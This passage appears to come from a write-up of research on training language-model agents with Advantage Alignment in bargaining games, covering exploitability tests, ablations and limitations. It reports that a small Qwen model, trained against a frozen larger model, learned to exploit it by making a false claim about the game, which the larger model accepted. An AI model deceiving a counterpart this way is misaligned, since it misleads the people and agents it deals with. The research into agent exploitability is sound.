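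Piche and colleagues also trained new partners against frozen agents, which tests exploitability more directly. A small Qwen model learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort. The Qwen model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and the larger model accepted the claim. Partners trained the same way against the Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate.

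During training, the agents played half their games against past versions of themselves. In the other item-dividing game, which has no messages, removing these past partners reduced the average payoff from 111.4 to 82.7, about what greedy agents earn. In Trust-and-Split, removing them made almost no difference (41.3 with them and 42.1 without). Agents trained with past partners but without the extra term still became greedy. These comparisons used only three runs each.

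Training was also unreliable, with two of the eight Trust-and-Split runs ending in greedy play. Those runs lower the average payoff between copies, but they can make the agents look more robust against greedy partners, because a greedy agent is harder to exploit. Training another model, Olmo 3, with the same settings failed in all three runs.

The results are encouraging for agents facing cheats, but they don't show how well separately trained Advantage Alignment agents would bargain with one another. The researchers tested each agent with a copy of itself, and no coins are lost when requests conflict. The games also have an obvious way to cooperate, which is to give each item to whoever values it more. In a game with several reasonable conventions, an agent that punishes greed might also punish a partner that sincerely considers a different split fair.
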